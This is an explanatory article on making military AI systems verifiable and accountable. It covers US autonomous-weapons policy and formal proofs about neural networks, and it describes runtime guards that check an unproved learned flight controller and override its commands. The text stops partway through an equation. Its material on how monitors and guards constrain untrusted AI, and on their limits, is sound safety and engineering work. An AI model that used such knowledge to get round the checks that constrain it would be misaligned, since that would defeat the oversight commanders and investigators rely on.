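# Technical approaches to verifiable and accountable military AI systems

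## What military AI must be able to show, and to whom

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgment, such as flying an aircraft, finding a vehicle in an image or drafting a plan. Some of it is built into weapons, and much of it handles maintenance, supply and intelligence reports. Research on making it verifiable and accountable addresses two linked needs. The people who rely on this software want grounds for relying on it before anything happens, and a way to establish afterwards who decided what.

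AI is different from autonomy, as Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out in its coverage of Pentagon policy. The two often come up together in this debate, and the difficult cases combine them. Autonomy means acting without a person directing each step. Heat-seeking missiles have had some autonomy for decades without any AI, while a language model that summarises reports for an officer is AI with almost no autonomy.

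### Three systems and what they have in common

The first example is a learned controller that flies an aircraft. Many times a second, it reads the aircraft's speed, height and attitude and the positions of other aircraft, then sets the throttle and control surfaces. Engineers train it by having it fly repeatedly in a simulator and rewarding the flights they like, rather than by writing rules for turning or climbing.

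A target recogniser takes a camera or radar image and returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.93". The score looks like a probability, but testing is needed to determine whether it can be treated as one.

The newest of the three is the decision-support agent, a language model that uses software tools to propose and order actions for a military staff, the officers who plan on a commander's behalf. It might query a database of enemy positions, compare routes and then send a drone to scout. Similar systems are on their way into service. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced an interoperable network of AI agents for commanders and promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV.

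All three typically rest on neural networks. A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit in it multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, in the commonest design only if the sum is positive:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. The units sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Engineers don't pick the weights by hand but train the network by running examples through it, measuring how wrong the answers are, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times.

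An inspector can learn little about a target recogniser by reading its code. In ordinary flight software, she can find the line that commands a climb below 150 metres. A target recogniser's code may fill a few pages, and it would look much the same if the network had been trained to identify flowers. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, of which there may be millions or billions, none of them labelled. An inspector can look up any single weight and find a value such as 0.0173, but she can't tell from it whether the network will mistake a school bus for a missile launcher.

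Testing every possible input is also infeasible. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. In a commentary on US policy, Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that this family of systems, deep neural networks, often has problems with transparency and explainability.

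### Verified, logged, accountable

A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a machine or a proof to check. "Stay at least 150 metres above the ground" becomes a specification once its author has settled which map or sensor determines ground level. "Do not endanger civilians" is not yet precise enough. Both may start as operator requirements, meaning what a system's commander or user needs it to do, avoid doing, report or stop doing.

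Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification, and validation means showing that the specification and the system suit the real task. Assurance is the wider goal, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required in a stated setting. A system's operating conditions are the range of environments and tasks that a claim of assurance covers.

An audit is an independent examination of what a system did and what its users did with it. It depends on an audit record, which stores inputs, outputs, versions and human decisions so that others can reconstruct an event. Accountability means that identifiable people must answer for those decisions to somebody with the power to demand an explanation and act on it, which a record can support but not create.

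It is easy to have some of these without the others. Suppose engineers have proved that the aircraft controller keeps the aircraft at least 150 metres above the ground and inside a boundary that the crew loads before take-off. One night the aircraft crosses into an ally's airspace because somebody loaded last week's boundary. The proof was sound, and the controller behaved as proved. If nobody recorded which file the aircraft carried, who loaded it and who approved the flight, the system's use is unaccountable even though the system is verified.

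Suppose another aircraft has an excellent recorder but no proof, and it flies into a hillside. Investigators can replay every sensor reading and command, and they can identify the officer who approved the sortie and the software version she approved. They can write an excellent report on the crash, but nobody should have flown the aircraft without proof.

The stray flight was also a failure of validation. The specification did not require the loaded boundary to match that day's orders, and a proof cannot verify a requirement missing from the specification.

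### Who is asking

Evidence that satisfies one person may be useless to another. A developer wants to find failures early and in enough detail to fix them, such as the exact image the recogniser got wrong or the sequence of gusts that put the controller into a spin. A summary score of 97 per cent does not help her much because it does not identify the cases that failed.

Commanders need to know where the system works, where it stops working and how to turn it off. They have little use for the exact image. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

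A legal reviewer assesses at an earlier stage whether forces could lawfully use the weapon as planned. For the target recogniser, the reviewer needs to know the intended targets, the places of use and the error rates in those places, since an error rate measured on a desert range is a poor guide to the rate in a port city.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, after reportedly outdated data had marked it as a military facility. The report does not establish that an AI system caused the error. To determine that, an investigator would need a record of which data entry the staff relied on, how old it was, what software handled it and who looked at the result. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not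 within the software itself". That rule is clear, but it is hard to apply fairly when nobody can reconstruct what the operator saw.

Allies also have reason to ask for evidence about a military AI system, because their soldiers may work near it and their citizens may live under its flight path. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona warned in a letter to the defence secretary that one bad incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflight (Gallego, 2026). He argued that this gives adversaries a motive to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. He also asked whether and how often the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

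The hardest audience to satisfy is probably the treaty partner, a rival state that has accepted limits on its own weapons and wants evidence that the other side is complying. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but there is little to count in software. The state that owns it will not want to show it, and a technician can load a different version after the inspectors leave.

### What the official texts ask for

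The central American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Its main rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define that phrase, or "verification" and "validation", although the directive requires both throughout.

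The Pentagon's definitions distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The same target recogniser can therefore be used in either class of weapon. If it points out tanks and an operator picks one, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the weapon to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley, it is autonomous, even though the recogniser is unchanged. Whether these definitions are still adequate is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them rather than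 replacing them.

The directive requires demanding kinds of tests but is vague about how much testing is enough. Hardware and software must go through verification, validation and realistic trials until there is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask the operator for further input. Changes made after the first operational tests need new testing, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that require more testing.

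The directive does not quantify how much confidence is sufficient, leaving a senior official to establish minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Under its definition of failure, keeping failures down means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so a weapon that never fires does not pass by default.

Operators must get an interface they can readily understand, accurate feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review at each stage. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems supervised by an operator are exempt from this senior review, and the deputy secretary may waive it for urgent military need.

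The official who spoke to NOTUS also claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this. It sets out a process for approving weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input, and the human judgment it requires may come earlier, when a commander decides to send the weapon.

The directive covers only weapon systems, which excludes unarmed platforms. It applies to the learned controller when the aircraft is armed, but not when the same aircraft only takes photographs. It also appears to exclude a staff agent that recommends targets from a headquarters computer, even if its advice leads to a strike.

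The directive also incorporates, for AI in weapons, five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Two bear directly on accountability. "Traceable" requires that relevant personnel understand the technology and how it was developed, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Governable" requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. On a close reading, "traceable" mostly concerns development. It would oblige the maker of a target recogniser to document the training images, but it does not plainly oblige anyone to store what the recogniser reported at a given time and who acted on it.

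Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive inadequate on ethics, law, accountability and security, and said it revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it. The criticism about accountability has merit, because the directive covers what must happen before fielding in much more detail than what records must be kept after a strike.

In July 2024 NATO published a summary of its revised AI strategy, which calls for an alliance-wide capability for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that draws on test centres in member countries. Without common methods, an ally that receives a certificate has to take it on trust. Directive 3000.09 does not provide such methods, because it deals with foreign states mainly through rules on sales and transfers.

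### Whether the directive has changed

The Cipher Brief reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries, lessons from the fighting in Iran and planned systems such as a space-based interceptor that would have about 90 seconds to hit a hypersonic missile. Senator Joni Ernst, who had asked the question, was worried about scale because the budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

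The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised that fielded systems would be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption, in line with the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, and Gallego feared that this would compromise testing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text as a Pentagon official, was less worried, telling NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

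The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No reissued directive had appeared by the beginning of December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. An unpublished revision is possible. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the change became known only when Bloomberg saw the document.

Congress may write some of these requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process statutory. The bill would also add requirements the directive lacks, including records of the data and logic behind target selection and a repository of failures and near misses. These additions would help the investigator more than anything now in the directive. They were not yet law in mid-November, when *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security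 Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

### Where the confidence should come from

None of these texts settles which kind of evidence ought to carry the weight, and on that engineers disagree.

- Advocates of formal verification want a mathematical proof, before use, that every behaviour covered by a model of the system satisfies the specification.
- Supporters of runtime assurance accept a controller that nobody can prove safe, provided that a runtime guard checks it in operation and can block, replace or adjust its actions.
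- Designers of hybrid systems would join learned components to explicit rules, logic or planners, so that people can check the parts that matter most.
- Test and safety engineers put their trust in trials under realistic conditions and in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use.
- Those who start from accountability ask above all for audit records good enough that an outsider can reconstruct a decision and find the people behind it.
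- Some critics hold that for certain uses, above all the choice of human targets, no combination of these methods is enough.

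## Proving properties before use: formal verification

The best argument for formal verification, or proof before use, is that testing can miss rare failures. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that developers of aircraft collision-avoidance software used to test it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By a common rule of thumb, n independent tests without a failure put the true failure rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so even if the software had passed every test, the upper bound would be about two failures per million encounters.

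That figure holds only if future encounters resemble the simulated ones. It may be good enough in peacetime, but an enemy who discovers a single approach angle that the software mishandles will use it every time.

A proof can establish that a property holds for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that lie between any two tested inputs, whereas a test checks only one. If the proof is sound and the mathematical model it relies on matches the real system, an adversary cannot find an input in that region that violates the property. When the property is false, the software that attempts the proof, called a verifier, can often produce a counterexample. This is an exact input that violates the property, so developers can start working on the fault immediately.

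### What the verifier needs

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification. For the learned controller, the system model contains the network's weights and, if the claim is about flight, equations for how the aircraft responds to its throttle and control surfaces. The environment model sets limits on wind strength, other aircraft's manoeuvres and sensor error. The specification might be the 150-metre floor. The verifier then proves that the modelled system meets the specification, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

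The environment model is hard to get right. If it lets other aircraft do anything physically possible, the verifier will report collisions that no controller could have prevented, but if it assumes they fly predictably, the proof doesn't apply to a hostile fighter. Engineers can assign probabilities to behaviour they have good data on and allow any behaviour within a set range elsewhere, but someone still has to choose that range.

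For some tasks, writing the specification is harder than proving that the system meets it. Nobody can define a tank in terms of pixel values, so proofs about target recognisers usually cover something narrower, such as whether small changes to one image can change its label.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, a and b, and one output, y:

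a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = a + b

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. So does b, which puts y between 0 and 2. The claim is true, but this calculation can't prove it because it doesn't account for the relationship between a and b. They are never large together, since neuron a is positive only when x₁ is the bigger input and b only when x₂ is.

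Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then b = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is bigger, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. So y never exceeds 1, and the claim holds with a margin.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a neuron that is either active, passing on the weighted sum of its inputs, or inactive, giving 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Verifiers can therefore split the problem into cases by neuron state, which they call branching. However, n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

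A shortcut that works on every network is unlikely to exist. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof builds logic out of neurons. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can compute "or". With enough such pieces, any verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all logic puzzles of a notoriously hard kind.

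Practical tools therefore try to split as rarely as possible. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, does this by constraint solving. It looks for a violation of the claim, in this case an input that makes y at least 1.5. It also treats each neuron's sum and output as separate quantities that may be temporarily inconsistent.

On the small network, the search might begin by setting a to 1 and b to 0.5. These values give the forbidden y of 1.5, but no input produces them. Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 makes a correct, but b must then be 0, which lowers y to 1. Raising b again breaks the match with the input. After a fixed number of failed repairs to the same neuron (five, in the published experiments), the solver splits on it. Neither branch allows y to reach 1.5, so no violation exists and the claim is proved. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth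 of the neurons settled the state of the rest. Marabou, Reluplex's successor, belongs to the same family of tools.

The other main approach, bound propagation, carries limits through the network layer by layer, as the interval calculation did, but uses sloping lines in place of fixed numbers. When a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. For the two neurons this gives:

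a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

b ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

Adding the two lines cancels the inputs and leaves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, does such calculations very quickly on graphics processors. It adjusts the bounds to tighten them and splits only where they remain too loose.

The lines are still too loose to prove some claims. In the small network, for example, y never exceeds x₁ + x₂. But when both inputs are 0, the lines allow y to be as high as 1, while its real value is 0, so the proof fails until the tool splits the problem into cases. When x₁ is the bigger input, y is x₁ − x₂, which can't exceed x₁ + x₂ because x₂ is never negative.

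The computation needed for a proof therefore depends less on the size of the network than on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the region under study. Most neurons stay in one state when the region covers only tiny changes to a single image, but far fewer do when it covers every position and speed an aircraft might have. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, usually with some loss of accuracy.

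### The collision-avoidance study

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified flight computers. Engineers had trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and together these took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It took in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scored five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

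The team wrote ten properties. Two of them required that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was directly ahead. Reluplex proved each of these on 42 networks, taking about eight hours in total for one and three and a half for the other. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

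Some properties were false. A rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice for a distant, slower intruder failed on 35 networks because they were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. This bias was later judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification. Another counterexample exposed a real error, an input on which a network gave a different result from the lookup table, which was to be corrected by retraining. Simulations had found this error before verification did.

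This was a large advance at the time, since earlier dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Still, all ten properties concern the advice given at a single moment, so none covers whether two aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

### What the tools can do now

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verification tools, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Organisers run each team's tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit on each question. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for seven tools.

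ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Three tools settled all 186 questions about it within a limit of 116 seconds per question, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or about 95 per cent. It settled 1,493 of them with a proof and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. Two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each accounted for 1,080 of the questions, and without those the share settled falls to 92 per cent. The table gives its results on a selection of benchmarks from Kaulen and colleagues, including two from a secondary track (the vision transformers and VGG-16).

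| Network | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
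| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Questions about the largest network in the table were settled without difficulty, but 75 questions about vision transformers with a tiny fraction of its weights remained open. One reason is that the people who set the transformer questions had removed those a simple method could settle. Another is that transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs.

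The properties being proved matter as much as the scores. In the moving-camera benchmark, the tool had to show that the label stays the same when the camera turns or shifts very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone's engine will shake its camera by more than that. The 94 proofs are valid, but a commander who heard that her recogniser was "verified against camera motion" would probably assume that they covered larger movements.

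Large language models, with their billions of weights, are well beyond this range. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification faces "severe scalability and specification challenges" when applied directly to such models. A proof for the decision-support agent would therefore have to cover something around the model, such as the rules that determine which of its orders go through.

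Verifiers are software, and some of their answers were wrong. The alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed 50 questions that each had a hidden counterexample, so "safe" was always the wrong answer. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, returned "safe" for 12 of them, and CORA did so for 18. On the CIFAR-100 images, NNV returned "safe" for 190 of 200 questions, but alpha-beta-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. This may be because NNV's entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV still came first on that benchmark under the strict scoring.

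How many errors each tool made depends on a rounding question. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and different processors can round differently, so an input that breaks a specification on one machine may just satisfy it on another. Under strict scoring, NeuralSAT had 5 wrong or unsupported answers and CORA had 2. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the counts rose to 17 and 20, and NNV went from none to 19. Alpha-beta-CROWN had none either way, though its team had designed several of the benchmarks. (The worst performer, SobolBox, had 55 errors or 437. It works by sampling, and its own description calls its "safe" answers unsound.)

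The rounding problem matters in practice for a military buyer because the processor on the aircraft is unlikely to be the one that ran the proof. As a longer-term remedy, Kaulen and colleagues hope to require every tool to output its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so the 2025 scores may already understate what the tools can do.

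### Following the network and the vehicle together

Proving that an aircraft stays above 150 metres requires closed-loop verification, which accounts for how each of the network's commands moves the aircraft and changes the network's next input. The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with the set of all states the aircraft might be in, computes a set that contains every state it could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a state at or below 150 metres, the property holds for the period analysed.

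A simple case shows why the network and the vehicle have to go into one calculation. Suppose an aircraft starts within 10 metres of its assigned height, and each second a small network orders a correction of half the error:

next error = error + correction

correction = −½ × error

An analyst who treats the error and the correction separately combines an error between −10 and 10 metres with a correction between −5 and 5, and concludes that the next error lies between −15 and 15. This range grows by half every second. After ten seconds it reaches about 577 metres either way, so the analyst can't rule out a crash. If the analyst keeps the link between error and correction, each error is half the last one, and after ten seconds the aircraft is within about a centimetre of its assigned height.

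Real aircraft don't follow such simple equations, so the tools approximate the links, which adds a little imprecision at every step. Over a long flight, this imprecision can grow too large for the result to be useful. One way to keep the links is to rewrite the network as equations of the same kind as the vehicle's, so that a single tool can analyze both. Verisig does this for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) includes Verisig in a short survey of verification approaches.

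Engineers can also avoid following the flight step by step. They look for a region of safe states and prove that no state inside it leads outside it at the next step. One such proof covers a flight of any length. In the height example, "within 10 metres" is such a region. The 2025 competition included 12 questions about networks that define these regions, for control tasks with states of two to six numbers. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12. Six of the regions were sound and six were not, which suggests that a learned safety region is not trustworthy until a verifier has checked it.

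Tools for closed-loop verification are compared each year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) described four tools, including CORA and a relative of alpha-beta-CROWN, applied to 12 benchmarks. The field is still small, considering that this is the kind of proof a flight-safety authority would most like to have.

### The ordinary software around the network

People write most of the code on an aircraft as explicit instructions, so formal verification has a longer record with this code than with software learned from data. The code includes the operating system, which decides which parts of memory each program may use, and the radio software, which handles incoming messages. A fault in either could let an attacker replace the controller, and anything proved about the original would no longer apply.

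The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which is the core program that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. It assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

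DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach against hackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The programme's engineers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter's mission computer, seL4 kept the camera software in a separate compartment, away from more critical programs. A professional hacking team then started with full control of that compartment. They could crash the camera software but could not break out of the compartment.

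That is impressive evidence about resistance to break-ins, though it comes from one team of attackers with limited time. It doesn't show whether a learned controller flies well, and a proved kernel will pass on the controller's bad commands as reliably as its good ones. DARPA's later programmes, including Cyber Assured Systems Engineering and PROVERS, have tried to reduce the effort of verification with tools meant for engineering teams without proof specialists.

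Separating programs in memory is not always enough, either, because an attack can still do harm by causing delay. De Niz, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, wrote in his slides that verification is "only effective if protected". In his design, a verified hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, protects a small trusted component from the unverified code around it. He pointed out that a drone can crash if a correct command misses its deadline, so the design includes guarantees on timing as well as memory.

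### The objection that proofs are about models

A formal proof applies to a mathematical model of an aircraft, so a critic can accept the proof and still doubt that the aircraft is safe to fly. One benchmark in the 2025 competition illustrates this problem. It tests whether a learned controller keeps a quadcopter stable, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 80 questions. The quadcopter in those questions is itself a small neural network that imitates a simplified, two-dimensional drone. The result is sound, but it applies to an approximation of a simplified model, not to a physical drone.

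One reply is to build the model's errors into the proof. In the height example, suppose gusts can push the aircraft up or down by as much as w metres each second. If the aircraft is 10 metres off its target height, it will be at most 5 + w metres off a second later. It will therefore always stay within 10 metres of the target if w is no more than 5, but the guarantee fails if w is larger. The critic can check this limit on w with an anemometer and a few test flights. However, every such allowance makes the proof harder to complete, and if the allowance is too generous, the property may no longer be true.

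Advocates also argue that testers depend on models as much as provers do, and are less open about it. Anyone who treats 1.5 million simulated encounters as evidence about real ones is relying on the simulator, usually without a list of its assumptions. A proof requires written assumptions from the start. Software on the aircraft can then check some of them in flight and raise an alarm if, for example, the wind exceeds the assumed limit. Researchers have also computed the weakest assumptions under which a property still holds, but so far only in simple cases.

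Zheng and colleagues concede more in their reply. They accept that a verified property of a model is useful in practice only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment. They would leave large learned models outside the trusted part of the system and use proof only for components and interfaces whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. This is probably the most realistic position for military systems that use such models, though it means giving up on proving the learned part itself.

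These replies deal only with errors that somebody has thought of. A model that allows for gusts, sensor noise and a manoeuvring enemy still omits whatever its developers did not foresee, such as the crew loading an outdated boundary file.

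## Guarding an unproved controller in flight: runtime assurance

Runtime assurance leaves the learned controller unproved and puts a small guard between it and the aircraft to check every command. The proof then has to cover only the guard and whatever it falls back on, so the controller can remain opaque.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives the main argument for this. Checking the guard doesn't get harder as the network grows, and engineers needn't repeat the check each time they retrain the network. A proof about the network itself applies to only one set of weights. Testing is no substitute either, because in commercial aviation a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody could fly a network for that long. The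 tutorial adds that a guard should increase engineers' confidence in a controller, but that they still need some confidence in it to begin with.

### Finding the last safe moment

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres. The guard must act before the aircraft descends to that height, because nothing can stop a dive instantly. It needs a simple, trusted backup controller to switch to, and engineers need to work out how much height the aircraft will lose before the backup stops the dive.

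Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. After a half-second delay, the backup controller's pull-up accelerates it upward at 30 m/s², which the crew would feel as about 4 g.

height lost during the delay = 100 × 0.5 = 50 m

height lost during the pull-up = 100² ÷ (2 × 30) ≈ 167 m

The recovery loses about 217 metres, so the guard must act by about 517 metres. At 600 metres the margin is 83 metres, which the dive uses up in 0.83 seconds. If the aircraft were descending at 120 m/s, the recovery would take 300 metres and there would be no margin left at 600. For any height H and rate of descent v,

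margin = H − 300 − 0.5v − v²/60

The safe set contains every state in which this margin is zero or more. It is smaller than the set of states that obey the rule. An aircraft at 400 metres, descending at 100 m/s, still obeys the 300-metre rule, but a 30 m/s² pull-up can no longer stop it from dropping below 300 metres.

Real aircraft also roll, turn and change speed, and engineers rarely have a neat formula for the safe set. Many guards therefore simulate the backup manoeuvre on board, over and over, from the aircraft's current state x. Write φ(t, x) for the state the aircraft would reach after t seconds under the backup controller, and h(x) for the distance to the nearest limit, which in the example is the height minus 300. The state x is in the safe set when

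h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in the backup set

The backup set is a small group of states in which engineers have shown the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as those in a circle flown at constant height. If the manoeuvre did not have to end in this set, a guard would accept one that kept the aircraft clear for T seconds and then flew it into a hill. A longer simulated manoeuvre makes more states count as safe, but also gives model errors more time to build up.

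### Switching to the backup

The Simplex architecture uses the safe set to operate a switch:

command = the learned controller's command, if the next state would be in the safe set

command = the backup controller's command, otherwise

Suppose the guard checks ten times a second, so the aircraft drops 10 metres between checks. At 530 metres the guard lets the dive continue, because a recovery started at 520 would still work. At 520 metres it switches, because 510 would be too low to start the recovery, and the backup controller levels the aircraft off at about 303 metres.

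The aircraft stays safe because it starts in the safe set, every command that the guard accepts leads to another state in the set, and the backup controller can keep the aircraft there whenever the guard rejects a command. This holds whatever commands the learned controller issues, provided that the model of the aircraft is accurate and that the guard runs on time and is isolated from the software it checks. De Niz's verified hypervisor provides that isolation.

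Engineers disagree about whether the backup controller needs a proof. Hobbs and colleagues describe one school that verifies the backup heavily. The other allows any backup, even a second neural network, because the guard checks each escape route before relying on it and stores the last one that passed. If the backup fails to find a new route, the aircraft flies the stored one.

The main practical drawback is abrupt switching. Near the edge of the safe set, the guard may flip rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators. Designers can reduce this by keeping the backup engaged until the aircraft meets a separate release condition.

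### Adjusting the command as little as possible

A control barrier function is a margin that a guard uses to limit commands continuously, well before the last safe moment. The rule is:

rate of change of the margin ≥ −α × margin

The designer picks the constant α. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large but cannot shrink at all once it reaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

In the altitude example, ignoring the half-second delay for simplicity, the margin at 600 metres is 133 metres. With α at 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 67 metres per second. The dive alone would shrink it by 100 metres per second, and each 1 m/s² of upward acceleration reduces that rate by 3.3, so the aircraft needs at least 10 m/s². If the learned controller commands 4 m/s², the guard raises it to 10; if it commands 12, the guard leaves it unchanged. When the margin reaches zero, the required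 acceleration is the full 30 m/s².

With α at 1, the guard would not yet interfere with a steady dive at 600 metres. It would step in later and more sharply. When the aircraft has several controls and several limits, the guard solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to the rule for every limit

The hard part is finding a margin that always leaves an allowable command. If the formula used a pull-up acceleration of 30 m/s² but the aircraft could achieve only 20, the rule would eventually require a command the aircraft couldn't carry out.

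### Guardrails on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16, modified so that experimental software can fly it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests on it of a guard called Guardrails, which combines features of both designs. It simulates a backup manoeuvre to find the margin, as a Simplex guard may do, but then blends two commands instead of switching:

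command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup controller's command

λ = e^(−β × margin), or 1 if the margin is zero or less

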